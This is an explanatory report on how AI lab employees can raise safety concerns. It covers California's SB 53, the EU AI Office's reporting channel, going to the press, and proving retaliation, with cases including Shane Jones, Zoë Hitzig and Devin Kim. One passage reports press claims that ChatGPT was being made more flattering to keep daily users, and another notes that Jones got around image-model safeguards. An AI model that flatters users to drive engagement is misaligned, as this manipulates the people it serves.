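In September, senators were also discussing a deal that would stop states from enforcing their laws on certain risks from AI models. In return, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Reuters reported this, citing a Senate aide and lobbyists, and the terms may have changed since the election. If Congress adopted a similar deal, the evaluator could report to a federal authority with the staff and power to check the missing test, which California can't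 currently guarantee.

Anthropic, which had supported SB 53, privately circulated a draft federal law. According to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, it would have barred states from requiring labs to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation, which would have cancelled most of the California, New York and Illinois laws. Wiblin is a strong critic of the draft, and Anthropic has said that it will rewrite the section on state laws. He accepts that the company has good reason to avoid giving the Trump administration broad discretion. But as he describes it, the draft would have removed most of the state rules that a lab employee can now report a company for breaking.

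### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, has an online reporting tool for whistleblowers. AIWI describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specifically for AI. Koch and Ganz advised on its creation, so they are not neutral judges of it.

The EU's AI Office enforces rules written for the most capable models. The AI Act requires companies to manage serious risks from models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the office gives them a waiver. Under the act's code of practice, companies must assess whether a model could help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation or weapons, and whether people could lose control of it. The code doesn't require a cyberattack to be autonomous, so a lab may still have to manage the risk from a model that needs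 a person to direct it.

Protection for employees depends on the EU's Whistleblower Directive. Kodama and Chen wrote in January 2026 that from August it would protect people who report breaches of the AI Act, if EU law governs their employment contracts. Each member state implements the directive through its own law, so an employee should ask a local lawyer what that law now covers. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. An American employee who calls California's hotline has no similar guarantee of a reply.

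The directive protects reports of breaches, but it is less restrictive in practice than section 1102.5 because the AI Act requires labs to assess and reduce serious risks. An employee who believes that a lab is ignoring such a risk can often describe this as a breach. If the evaluator worked in Paris and the lab had disclosed the failed test but done nothing about it, the evaluator would probably have a violation to report.

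An evaluator in San Francisco could also use the AI Office's tool, but would be taking a greater risk. The office is not a federal authority under section 1107.1, and it is doubtful whether a foreign body counts as a government agency under section 1102.5. Companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives the competent authorities information about serious risks from their models, provided the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. The promise isn't limited to staff in Europe, but it was made to the EU, and an American employee who lost their job might have no way to enforce it.

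## Going to the press or the public

Some lab employees go public because no authority can act on what they know, or because an authority has had their report for months and done nothing. Others only want to explain why they are leaving. In the United States, employees who go public give up most of the legal protection they could have had by reporting to an attorney general.

### Five ways to go public

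| Form | What it reveals | Can the person stay anonymous? | What can they take back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous tip to a journalist | A lead or an account, often without documents | Usually from readers. The journalist normally knows who they are, and the lab may work it out | They can stop helping, but the journalist can keep looking |
| Named interview | The person's own account, and the job that makes it credible | No | They can correct a statement but not unsay it |
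| Public resignation | A judgement on the company, sometimes with the events behind it | No | Not the statement, and rarely the job |
| Open letter | A shared demand, usually without confidential facts | Sometimes. Six of the thirteen people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter withheld their names | They can remove their name, but copies of the letter remain |
| Document leak | The lab's own words, including passages unrelated to the concern | Possibly, but the lab may know who opened the file | Nothing |

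A journalist can promise to protect a source, but the lab can still search its own records for the source's identity, as OpenAI reportedly did with a special version of ChatGPT. Labs have a harder time identifying any one source when there are many. According to AIWI, eight people told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days, and more than 30 current and former xAI workers told Business Insider about users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

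Documents are riskier to hand over but much harder for a company to dismiss. In August 2025 Reuters reported on a 200-page Meta policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. AIWI lists the source as an anonymous Meta employee. Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. Reporters could see from the document that Meta's lawyers and chief ethicist had approved the policy. Otherwise, Meta could have blamed the chatbots' behavior on a single engineer or a faulty model.

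### What the law protects

Neither of California's two main whistleblower statutes protects an employee for talking to a journalist. The federal trade secret immunity doesn't either, and the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't. The First Amendment restrains the government, not private employers. Federal labour law protects many employees who speak out together about their pay and working conditions, even to the press, but it probably wouldn't cover a warning that a model endangers the public.

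An employee who has already reported to the Attorney General is still protected for that report, but not for a later press interview. Someone who resigns before the interview can no longer be fired but still has a duty of confidentiality.

The EU does protect some public disclosures. Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), the person must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach the directive covers. Its Article 15, *Public disclosures*, also requires at least one of the following:

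- The person reported to an authority, whether or not they had reported internally first, and no appropriate action followed in time. An authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases.
- The person had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as an emergency or a risk of irreversible damage.
- The person had reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve nothing, for example because someone might destroy the evidence or the authority was itself involved.

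An internal report that the company ignores does not meet the first condition on its own. These conditions don't apply where a country's own press freedom law protects sources who go straight to a newspaper. Some member states may be late in applying the directive to breaches of the AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Suppose the evaluator whose lab left a failed cyberattack test out of its safety report works in Paris. The lab has done nothing about the risk, and the evaluator reports this to the EU's AI Office on February 1. A newspaper interview on February 10 would not meet the first condition, because the office would still have months to respond. An interview in August probably would, if the office had done nothing. If the office had investigated and found the lab's safeguards adequate, the evaluator could hardly claim the office had failed to act just because they disagreed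 with its finding.

If the lab planned to release the model on February 12, the evaluator might instead rely on the second condition, which requires reasonable grounds to expect serious harm. One failure in a simulation may not be enough. The third condition would not help someone who only feared their manager's reaction to an internal report, since they could go to the AI Office in confidence. They would have a much stronger case under that condition if they had evidence that the lab was deleting its test logs.

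An evaluator who meets the conditions keeps the protection even if they spoke anonymously and the lab later identifies them. They are also not liable for revealing trade secrets if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. This necessity condition is a good reason to give the newspaper the test result rather than the whole log. An evaluator who gave the same interview in San Francisco would have no protection under either state statute, however long the Attorney General had taken.

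### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, took his concerns to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, about three months after reporting them internally. His account is in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), a letter to the company's board with his earlier letters attached.

In early December 2023, while testing OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 on his own initiative, Jones found a way around some of its safeguards. Microsoft used the model in its image generator, Copilot Designer. He reported the flaw to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI, and he did. On December 14, with the flaw still unfixed, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend the model. He told his managers about the post. His direct manager soon replied that Microsoft's legal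 department was demanding that he delete it and would email him the reasons. Jones deleted the post, but says he never received the reasons.

His post revealed that the flaw existed but not how to exploit it. But he had waited only about two weeks, and security researchers often give a company around 90 days to fix a problem before they publish. Microsoft may therefore have had a legitimate reason to object, which makes it odd that the company didn't give him one.

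On January 30, 2024, Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and Washington State's attorney general, and later met staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. A post on an internal Microsoft forum in February received more than 70,000 views. On March 6 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw Copilot Designer, or at least add warnings and change its Android age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

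Jones had good evidence about the images. The prompt "car accident" sometimes produced sexualised pictures of women, and other prompts produced teenagers with assault rifles. He gave the board more than 200 examples, and CNBC successfully repeated his tests, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). He also described things only an insider could have seen. Microsoft's address for reporting AI problems forwarded messages to five employees and gave no tracking number, and a senior leader for Copilot Designer told him reports sent there didn't reach the product team.

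Jones inferred other parts of his case. He suspected that Microsoft had made him delete the letter to avoid bad publicity, but acknowledged that he didn't know. He presented the fake explicit images of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 as the kind of abuse he had feared, though the reports only alleged that people had made them with tools like Microsoft's. He thought violent images could harm children's mental health, but did not identify a child whom Copilot Designer had harmed. OpenAI had already disclosed the sexualisation of women in a technical document in October 2023, but Jones complained to the FTC that Microsoft marketed the product as safe for everyone without telling ordinary users about such risks.

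Microsoft said it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). Jones replied that he had used the official reporting system, which closed his case and referred him to OpenAI's website, according to AIWI's *Shane Jones*. Both companies said they had investigated immediately and found no problem with their existing safeguards.

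Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer, but some users who tried prompts like Jones's after the press coverage found they no longer worked. The company also added safeguards in response to the Swift images, so it is hard to tell how much of the change was due to him. The FTC confirmed it had received his letter, and there is no public sign that it did anything else. OpenAI later met Jones and publicly thanked him for finding another flaw. He still works at Microsoft, according to AIWI.

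His case is less encouraging for lab employees than it looks, because anyone with access to Copilot Designer could check his main claim without seeing a confidential document. An engineer who says that a launch document misstates a test would have to show a journalist the test logs to prove it.

### Zoë Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the week the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years there working on how it built and priced its models. She explained her resignation in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*.

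Hitzig's essay contained almost nothing confidential. She described advertising rules that OpenAI had already published. Relying on press reports, she also wrote that the company was reportedly optimising ChatGPT for daily users, probably by making it more flattering, but she did not say whether she had seen this herself. She drew on inside knowledge mainly in judging that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

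The harm she feared had not happened yet. People had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she thought advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She didn't object to all advertising, and she expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's rules. But she thought the revenue would give the company strong reasons to override those rules later, much as Facebook had weakened its early promises on privacy. She proposed alternatives, including a surcharge on businesses that use AI to replace paid work, to fund free access, and an independent board with binding power over how companies use conversations for advertising.

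Later events partly support her. In January OpenAI promised to label the ads, to keep them from influencing answers, and not to show them near sensitive topics such as health during its test, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI to Show Ads in ChatGPT for Logged-In U.S. Adults* (2026). In August it still labelled them and said they did not influence answers, but it was preparing to let users opt in to personalised ads that draw on their conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (2026). Southern's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) counts four changes to the advertising rules since March.

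None of these changes clearly broke a promise. Advertisers still can't read conversations, and OpenAI could accept an advertisement for a health product while keeping it away from conversations about health. Asking users to opt in is also stricter than the approach it described in January, which let people turn personalisation off.

The incentive Hitzig warned about has grown. OpenAI announced on August 31 in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI argues that the revenue helps pay for free access to a product that more than a billion people use every week, a benefit Hitzig also took seriously. There is no public evidence yet of the manipulation she feared, though outsiders might struggle to detect it.

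### Two resignations from Anthropic

Hitzig named a product and a mechanism. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, was less specific when he left on the day she resigned, with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that he wrote of repeatedly seeing how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say why he was leaving. A letter this general reveals no secrets, but it also contains nothing a regulator or a journalist can check.

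Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 drew a stronger response. Coxon, 27, worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. He had moved from OpenAI earlier that year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

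Coxon's most informative disclosure was his claim that executives and senior researchers who sound measured in the press had told him privately that they feared a catastrophe. Outsiders can't check private conversations, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Other current employees endorsed his concerns. Their support makes it much harder to dismiss Coxon as one disillusioned employee, but it doesn't make his forecast that AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 any more certain.

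Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule. He called its safety work sincere, according to reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. He thought no company could responsibly build AI more capable than people unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. Neither a compliance department nor the Attorney General's hotline can do much with that complaint, so speaking publicly may be the only route that makes sense for someone who objects to the race itself.

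### What AIWI's case studies found

AIWI searched for whistleblowing cases at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 of them, six about named people and sixteen about anonymous disclosures. It says it focused on AI safety and the leading AI companies, although the named cases include Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook and Lukasz Krupski's about Tesla. It used public information and asked the whistleblowers for comment, but not all of them commented. It did not contact the companies.

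AIWI reports that most of the named whistleblowers raised their concerns internally first. It labels four of the six cases this way: Jones, Krupski, and Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson, both of Google. It labels the other two, Haugen's case and the "Right to Warn" letter, as external only. The tendency to report internally first fits the research on other industries, but six cases are too few to establish a rate.

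AIWI also found that all six cases affected the company involved. Some of the effects were large. Krupski's reports contributed to a recall of two million Teslas, and Poulson's resignation contributed to the end of a censored search engine that Google was building for China. But AIWI counts public scrutiny as an effect, and someone whose disclosure attracted no attention would be unlikely to appear in the collection, so the result is weak evidence of what the next person who goes public can expect to achieve.

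The evidence on legislation is also mixed. AIWI credits Haugen's case with significantly influencing new laws in Europe, and Kokotajlo's with doing the same in California. But in its announcement of the case studies, AIWI says the direct link between Kokotajlo's case and policy is unknown.

The reported shift to anonymous sources is plausible but hard to measure. AIWI selected 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety, and concluded that anonymous reporting now far outpaces named disclosure. But it published only six of a larger number of named cases, so the difference between six and 16 mostly reflects which cases AIWI chose to write up.

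Several of the sixteen cases are also not anonymous disclosures by lab employees. A story about xAI's Pentagon contract relied on a former Pentagon official, one about the government's use of xAI's chatbot Grok came partly from federal employees, and one about OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics had named sources. AIWI also miscounted slightly in its summary, which attributes six cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, while its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI.

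Some of the consequences AIWI lists may have had other causes. French police raided xAI's offices days after The Washington Post reported former employees' accounts of the company's sexual content, but the police had probably planned the raid before the article appeared. The link is much clearer for Meta, which revised the document that Reuters had asked about.

### Public pressure and its costs

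Public criticism by staff can change a lab's behaviour when the lab needs those staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some OpenAI researchers had openly criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to support a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. OpenAI says it bases its policies on what it sees in its own technology, and Curi notes that executives were also responding to a wider political backlash.

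The best-paid researchers have this influence because labs compete fiercely to hire them. The workers who reviewed Grok's conversations for xAI are easier to replace, so they had to act as a group, stay anonymous and go to a newspaper.

Publicity can also expose decisions that most of a lab's staff don't know about. When Anthropic's draft federal law leaked, Wiblin and other critics could object to it, and the company agreed to rewrite part of it. Press reports can add evidence for a claim that looked weak at first. In 2024 Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's claim about inadequate testing of GPT-4 in Bing. The following March, a Wall Street Journal reporter who had done more than 250 interviews described a GPT-4 test in India that Microsoft had run without a safety committee's approval.

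The labs have reasonable objections to public disclosure, and the most serious ones are about leaked documents. A file that proves a lab skipped a test may also show competitors how its model works. Details of how someone got around a safeguard could help others do the same, and a journalist may not recognise which details are dangerous. If the allegation is wrong, the lab may be unable to refute it without publishing more secrets.

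Leaks can also damage trust inside the lab. Transformer describes executives' fear that their companies could become unmanageable if staff can release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. OpenAI made a related argument when it fired its three safety researchers, telling Axios that they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. Executives who expect leaks may share sensitive information with fewer people, so fewer employees could notice a problem. Leaks can also harm the leaker's colleagues. The three researchers deny being the source of the article about OpenAI's Astra model, but the article set off the inquiry that led to their firing.

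These objections apply much less to a resignation essay like Hitzig's, which exposed no designs or weaknesses. They are also weaker when an employee can report a problem without handing over a document. The engineer with the misleading launch document could suggest that a reporter ask the lab how many times it ran the test and whether it published every result. Even that tip might breach the engineer's contract, and the lab could refuse to answer. But the tip would reveal almost nothing to competitors, and if the engineer had misunderstood the logs, the lab could correct the mistake before the newspaper printed it.

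## Retaliation: how it is proved and what the law offers

Whistleblower law seldom stops a lab from firing someone, but it lets that person sue afterwards. To win, they have to connect the firing to what they reported. Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI, is trying to do this in a California court. His lawsuit claims that he repeatedly complained about weak safety work on the chatbot Grok, and that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to company leaders. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that xAI and its owner, SpaceX, did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

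SB 53 doesn't help Kim, because it took effect in January 2026. Section 1102.5 covers only reports of lawbreaking, which may be why his lawyers wrote that he had warned xAI its neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" unlawful acts, though such a warning is weaker than a report that the company has already broken the law. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* describes a more specific allegation by Kim, that Ba misrepresented figures to avoid an audit required by EU rules, but section 1102.5 lists only local, state and federal rules.

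### From exclusion to blacklisting

Dismissal is the easiest form of retaliation to identify, since it has a date and usually a known decision-maker. Other forms leave less evidence.

| What the lab does | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|
| Fires the employee | The firing is easy to prove. The dispute is about the reason |
| Cancels equity or shuts the employee out of a share sale | There is a record, but the contract may give the company discretion, as OpenAI's did |
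| Gives a poor performance review | A sudden drop after good reviews is useful evidence, but managers can usually find a real fault |
| Takes away a project or the computing power it needs | Hard, because labs often move people and chips between projects |
| Leaves the employee out of meetings | Hard. There may be no record, and one missed meeting is probably too minor to count |
| Discourages other employers from hiring them | Very hard. The employee may never find out |

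SB 53 forbids retaliation without defining it. Under California's employment discrimination law, courts ask whether the treatment materially affected someone's job. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oréal* (2005), the state's supreme court let them consider a series of smaller acts together. If courts read SB 53 the same way, an engineer who loses a project, a promotion and access to computing power over six months may have a claim, even if no single loss would be enough alone.

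California also forbids employers from using misrepresentation to prevent a former employee from getting another job. But a manager who tells a friend at another lab that someone is "difficult" may only be giving an opinion, not misrepresenting a fact. Because few companies train the most advanced models, a handful of such conversations could make it much harder for that person to find similar work.

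The forum guide *How to Stay Healthy and Well* describes a more unusual tactic. Its author, who reports a threat from the leader of an AI lab, tried to hire a lawyer, but several large firms refused. A senior executive had apparently consulted each firm first and told it just enough to create a conflict of interest. The author doesn't name the lab or the firms, so outsiders can't check this. The guide's advice to get written confirmation that a firm has no conflict before describing the case is still sensible.

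A lab could also put pressure on an employee's family. The Institute for Law & AI points out that SB 53 doesn't protect relatives, although couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The law also doesn't explicitly stop a lab from trying to identify who made an anonymous internal report.

### How a claim works under SB 53

Covered employees, the safety staff whom SB 53 protects, can sue under section 1107.1. They have to prove three things before the lab has to prove anything:

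1. They made a report that the law protects, to a recipient it lists, with reasonable cause to believe what they reported.
2. The lab harmed them, for example by firing them.
3. The report was a contributing factor in the lab's decision. They must prove this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means that it is more likely than not.

According to the text on FindLaw, the lab can still win if it shows by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for "legitimate, independent reasons" even without the report. This standard means showing that something is highly probable, though the law gives no percentage. If a judge thought it 60% likely that the lab would have fired the employee anyway, the lab would win under the ordinary standard but lose under this one.

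California's general whistleblower law applies the same test to staff who report lawbreaking but aren't covered employees. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the state's supreme court held that they don't have to prove the employer's stated reason was false, so an employee can win even if the lab's complaint about them is true.

The third step usually depends on timing and on whether managers knew about the report, because they can't retaliate over a report they have never heard of. WhatsApp's former head of security is suing Meta for retaliation, and Meta argues that even the fourth version of his complaint doesn't show that the managers responsible knew about his reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

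The better an anonymous reporting channel hides an employee's identity, the harder it is for the employee to prove later that the people who fired them knew they had made the report. If colleagues have already guessed who made it, the employee may be safer confirming it in writing.

### When the employee really did break a rule

Suppose the evaluator whose San Francisco lab left a failed cyberattack test out of its safety report had copied the test log to a personal laptop in January to work on it over a weekend. The lab's rules forbid such copying. The evaluator tells a manager about the omission on March 3 and reports it to the California Attorney General on March 10. An official asks the lab about the test on March 24. Two days later, the lab's security staff search the evaluator's accounts and find the copy. On April 2, the lab fires the evaluator for mishandling confidential information.

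The evaluator can easily prove the protected report and the harm. The dates also help with the third step, because the search came two days after the official's question. The evaluator's lawyer would want to know who ordered the search and whether security searched anyone else with access to the log. If security searched only the evaluator, a court could well conclude that the report contributed to the dismissal, but the connection would be much weaker if all nine people with access were searched because a competitor had obtained the log.

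The lab then has to prove that it would have fired the evaluator anyway. Showing that the evaluator broke the rule, or that the rule allows dismissal, isn't enough. The best evidence is how the lab treated other people who broke the same rule.

| What the lab's records show | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Twelve colleagues copied logs home in the past year, and the lab sent each of them a reminder | The evaluator wins |
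| The lab had never caught anyone else doing this | Uncertain, which favours the evaluator because the lab has the burden of proof |
| The lab fired all three people it had caught before | The lab has a good chance of winning |
| A routine scan found the copy in February, and the lab had decided to dismiss the evaluator before March 3 | The lab wins |

The evaluator can also argue that the lab's reason wasn't "independent" of the report. Even if the lab fires everyone it catches, it caught this person only because it went looking after the report. The lab could reply that reporting shouldn't exempt someone from rules that apply to everyone else. Both arguments are reasonable, and the statute doesn't settle the question. If the lab had found the copy only after the firing, the copy could not have been the reason for it, though it might still reduce the damages.

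In a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed researchers, outsiders can't see how the company has treated others who broke the same rules, but an employee who sues can demand the records. The evaluator would still have had a much easier case without the copy on the laptop.

### Whether the employee must prove a motive

Federal law uses a very similar test in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people at listed companies who report fraud or securities violations. Federal rulings on that act are a useful guide to SB 53, though they don't bind California courts interpreting it.

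The most important recent ruling concerned Trevor Murray, who researched mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS and had to certify that his reports were independent. He told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to make the reports more favourable. The supervisor told him to write what the business wanted and eventually recommended removing him, despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS fired Murray in 2012, saying this was part of a cost-cutting campaign that eliminated thousands of jobs.

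A jury believed Murray, but UBS argued on appeal that he should have had to prove "retaliatory intent", something like hostility towards him. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in 2024, according to Justia's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employee has to show that the report contributed to the decision, and can do so with or without proof of hostility.

This would matter at a lab because managers who remove a critic may feel no malice and may sincerely believe that the person's repeated objections are slowing down the launch. Under the *Murray* approach, that belief wouldn't protect the company if the person's protected reports were part of the reason for firing them.

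In February 2025 the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, threw out the verdict for Murray again, this time because the trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The majority in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025) held that the report must actually help cause the firing. It gave the example of a company that asks its lawyers about the risk of being sued before it fires a whistleblower. The report has affected how the company goes about the firing, but hasn't made the firing more likely.

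The distinction is sound, but it gives employers another way to challenge a verdict. Murray told the Supreme Court in his *Murray v UBS Securities Petition* (2025) that eight other federal appeals courts use the broader definition. The Second Circuit's list of cases that use that definition includes one from the appeals court that covers California. The Supreme Court declined to hear Murray's appeal in November 2025, more than 13 years after UBS fired him, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower’s Jury Award* (2025). A California court interpreting SB 53 could adopt either definition.

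### Employees who report only to the company

Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty Trust, reported possible securities violations to senior management, and the company fired him. He had not told the SEC, and he did not file a complaint under Sarbanes-Oxley, which has a 180-day deadline. He sued instead under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Dodd-Frank appealed to employees because they could go straight to federal court, had years to do so and could receive double back pay, as Holland & Knight's *Case Summaries for Ohio v. American Express Co. and Digital Realty Trust* (2017) explains. But the act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. In 2018 all nine justices agreed that Somers didn't qualify because he hadn't reported to the SEC, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*.

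An employee who wants Dodd-Frank's protection must therefore report to the SEC first. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports as well as reports to the SEC (National Law Review, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Dodd-Frank Act Whistleblower Protections*), but generally not at privately held companies.

Suppose an engineer tells only a manager that their lab has misled investors about its safety tests, and the lab then fires them. At Google, whose parent is a listed company, the engineer could use Sarbanes-Oxley but not Dodd-Frank. At a privately held lab, they would probably have neither. They would still have a claim under section 1102.5 if they worked in California. *Digital Realty* gives such an engineer a reason to contact the SEC early, but it makes no difference to someone whose concern is unrelated to securities, since neither federal act would cover that concern.

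### What a successful claim is worth

Section 1107.1 doesn't set an amount for damages. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, writing for employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, reads the law as letting covered employees recover damages for any harm they suffered. A lab researcher's largest loss may be equity, and the two sides could disagree widely about the value of shares that nobody can yet sell. Lost pay is easier to calculate, but someone who quickly finds another job loses less of it. Kim, who is seeking punitive damages as well as compensation, has since become president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

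A court can also order the lab to pay a successful employee's reasonable legal fees, though it doesn't have to. The 2025 ruling cost Murray a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, according to Insurance Journal's *UBS Whistleblower Verdict Thrown Out Despite Supreme Court Win* (2025). If he had won the verdict but had to pay those bills himself, he would have ended up about $867,000 worse off.

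An injunction could be more useful than money because it can come much sooner. A covered employee can ask a California court for a temporary order, which might require the lab to reinstate them while the case continues. They need only show reasonable cause to believe that the lab broke section 1107.1. The judge must also consider whether the lab's conduct would deter other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

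But a temporary order can't stop a lab from disciplining or firing someone for conduct unrelated to the retaliation claim. The evaluator's lab would argue that copying the log was unrelated. The evaluator would answer that the lab discovered the copying only because of the report. The judge might therefore have to address the main dispute within weeks.

The government penalty for retaliation is small. California's Labor Commissioner can impose fines of up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, according to the Institute for Law & AI. That is less than 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue. The same developer can be fined up to $1 million for a misleading statement about a catastrophic risk, which is 100 times the maximum fine for retaliating against the employee who reported it.

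Even that fine may not always apply, because it comes from section 1102.5, and section 1107.1 sets no penalty of its own. If a lab fires a covered employee for reporting a danger that involves no violation of the law, the employee can sue, but it is unclear whether the commissioner could fine the company. Damages, legal fees and bad publicity are therefore likely to deter labs much more than the fine.

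### How often whistleblowers suffer

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how often AI labs retaliate. AIWI cites research by Kohn and colleagues in which internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of federal corporate retaliation cases. Because most people report internally, this figure doesn't show that doing so is riskier than reporting externally.

Suppose 1,000 employees report a problem, of whom 970 start inside the company, the same share as in the Australian surveys of public servants, and 30 go straight outside. If employers punish 10% of the first group and 30% of the second, they punish 97 internal reporters and nine external ones. Internal reporters then make up about 92% of those punished, although going outside was three times as risky.

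To compare the risks, researchers would need to know how many people reported by each route and what share of each group suffered retaliation. Legal cases also leave out people who lost a project and never sued, and the law affects who sues, since people without a claim have little reason to. The 90% figure is still useful to a lawyer because it shows that internal reports often end in litigation, but it can't show whether the evaluator should go to a manager or to the Attorney General.

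*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed because they exposed the fraud.

The 82% figure comes from an unusual group. Employees exposed only a minority of the frauds, so it is based on a few dozen people at most, all of whom had accused a large company of a fraud serious enough to become public. The study doesn't include employees who told a manager about a mistake and saw the company correct it, and it relies on the whistleblowers' own accounts of why their employers acted. Most of the period it covers came before Sarbanes-Oxley, and all of it before Dodd-Frank. The figure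 is a reasonable warning for someone about to expose a major scandal under their own name, but it probably greatly overstates the risk for an engineer who asks a colleague to correct a launch document.

### Deadlines, arbitration and visas

An employee can lose a good claim by waiting. A Sarbanes-Oxley complaint must normally reach the Department of Labor within 180 days. Section 1107.1 sets no deadline, but California generally allows three years for claims based on a statute, so that is probably the limit for damages. The deadline for complaining to the Labor Commissioner is one year. Kim sued almost nine months after xAI fired him, which would have been too late for Sarbanes-Oxley. An employee who signs a general release in return for severance pay may also give up the claim.

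Labs may also be able to keep a claim out of court. Federal law usually requires courts to enforce arbitration clauses in employment contracts, and SB 53 contains no exception. (Sarbanes-Oxley does, so an employer can't use a clause signed in advance to force a claim under that act into arbitration.) An arbitrator would have to apply SB 53's burden of proof, and a California court could still grant a temporary order if the arbitrator's decision might otherwise come too late. But there would be no jury and very little chance of appeal. The rulings would also be private, so other employees still wouldn't know, for example, who counts as a covered employee.

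A dismissal is more urgent for someone on a work visa. Employees with an H-1B, the visa that many foreign engineers hold, normally have up to 60 days after their job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change their immigration status or leave the country. If the lab was also sponsoring their application for permanent residence, they may have to restart part of it. They can still sue from abroad, but it is harder, and a verdict several years later won't restore the life they had in the United States.

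A temporary order within the 60 days might help, but a lawyer would have to prepare the request almost immediately. Employees on visas therefore have an especially good reason to see both an employment lawyer and an immigration lawyer before they report.

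## Does advice before disclosure lead to better decisions?

An employee who judges a concern alone may stay silent about a real danger or raise the alarm about something harmless. Supporters of consultation argue that asking a knowledgeable outsider makes both mistakes less likely, and has almost no downside if the question reveals no secrets. Whether consultation improves decisions depends mostly on how often the outsider's advice is correct.

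### How accurate an adviser has to be

Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab employees have 100 concerns, of which 30 are about real dangers and 70 are unfounded. The employees can't tell them apart, so each concern looks 30% likely to be real. An adviser judges 80% of each kind correctly.

The adviser will call 38 concerns serious, of which 24 are real and 14 are unfounded. A "serious" verdict therefore raises the probability of a real danger from 30% to 63%. The adviser will call the other 62 concerns not serious. Six of those are real, so a "not serious" verdict lowers the probability to about 10%.

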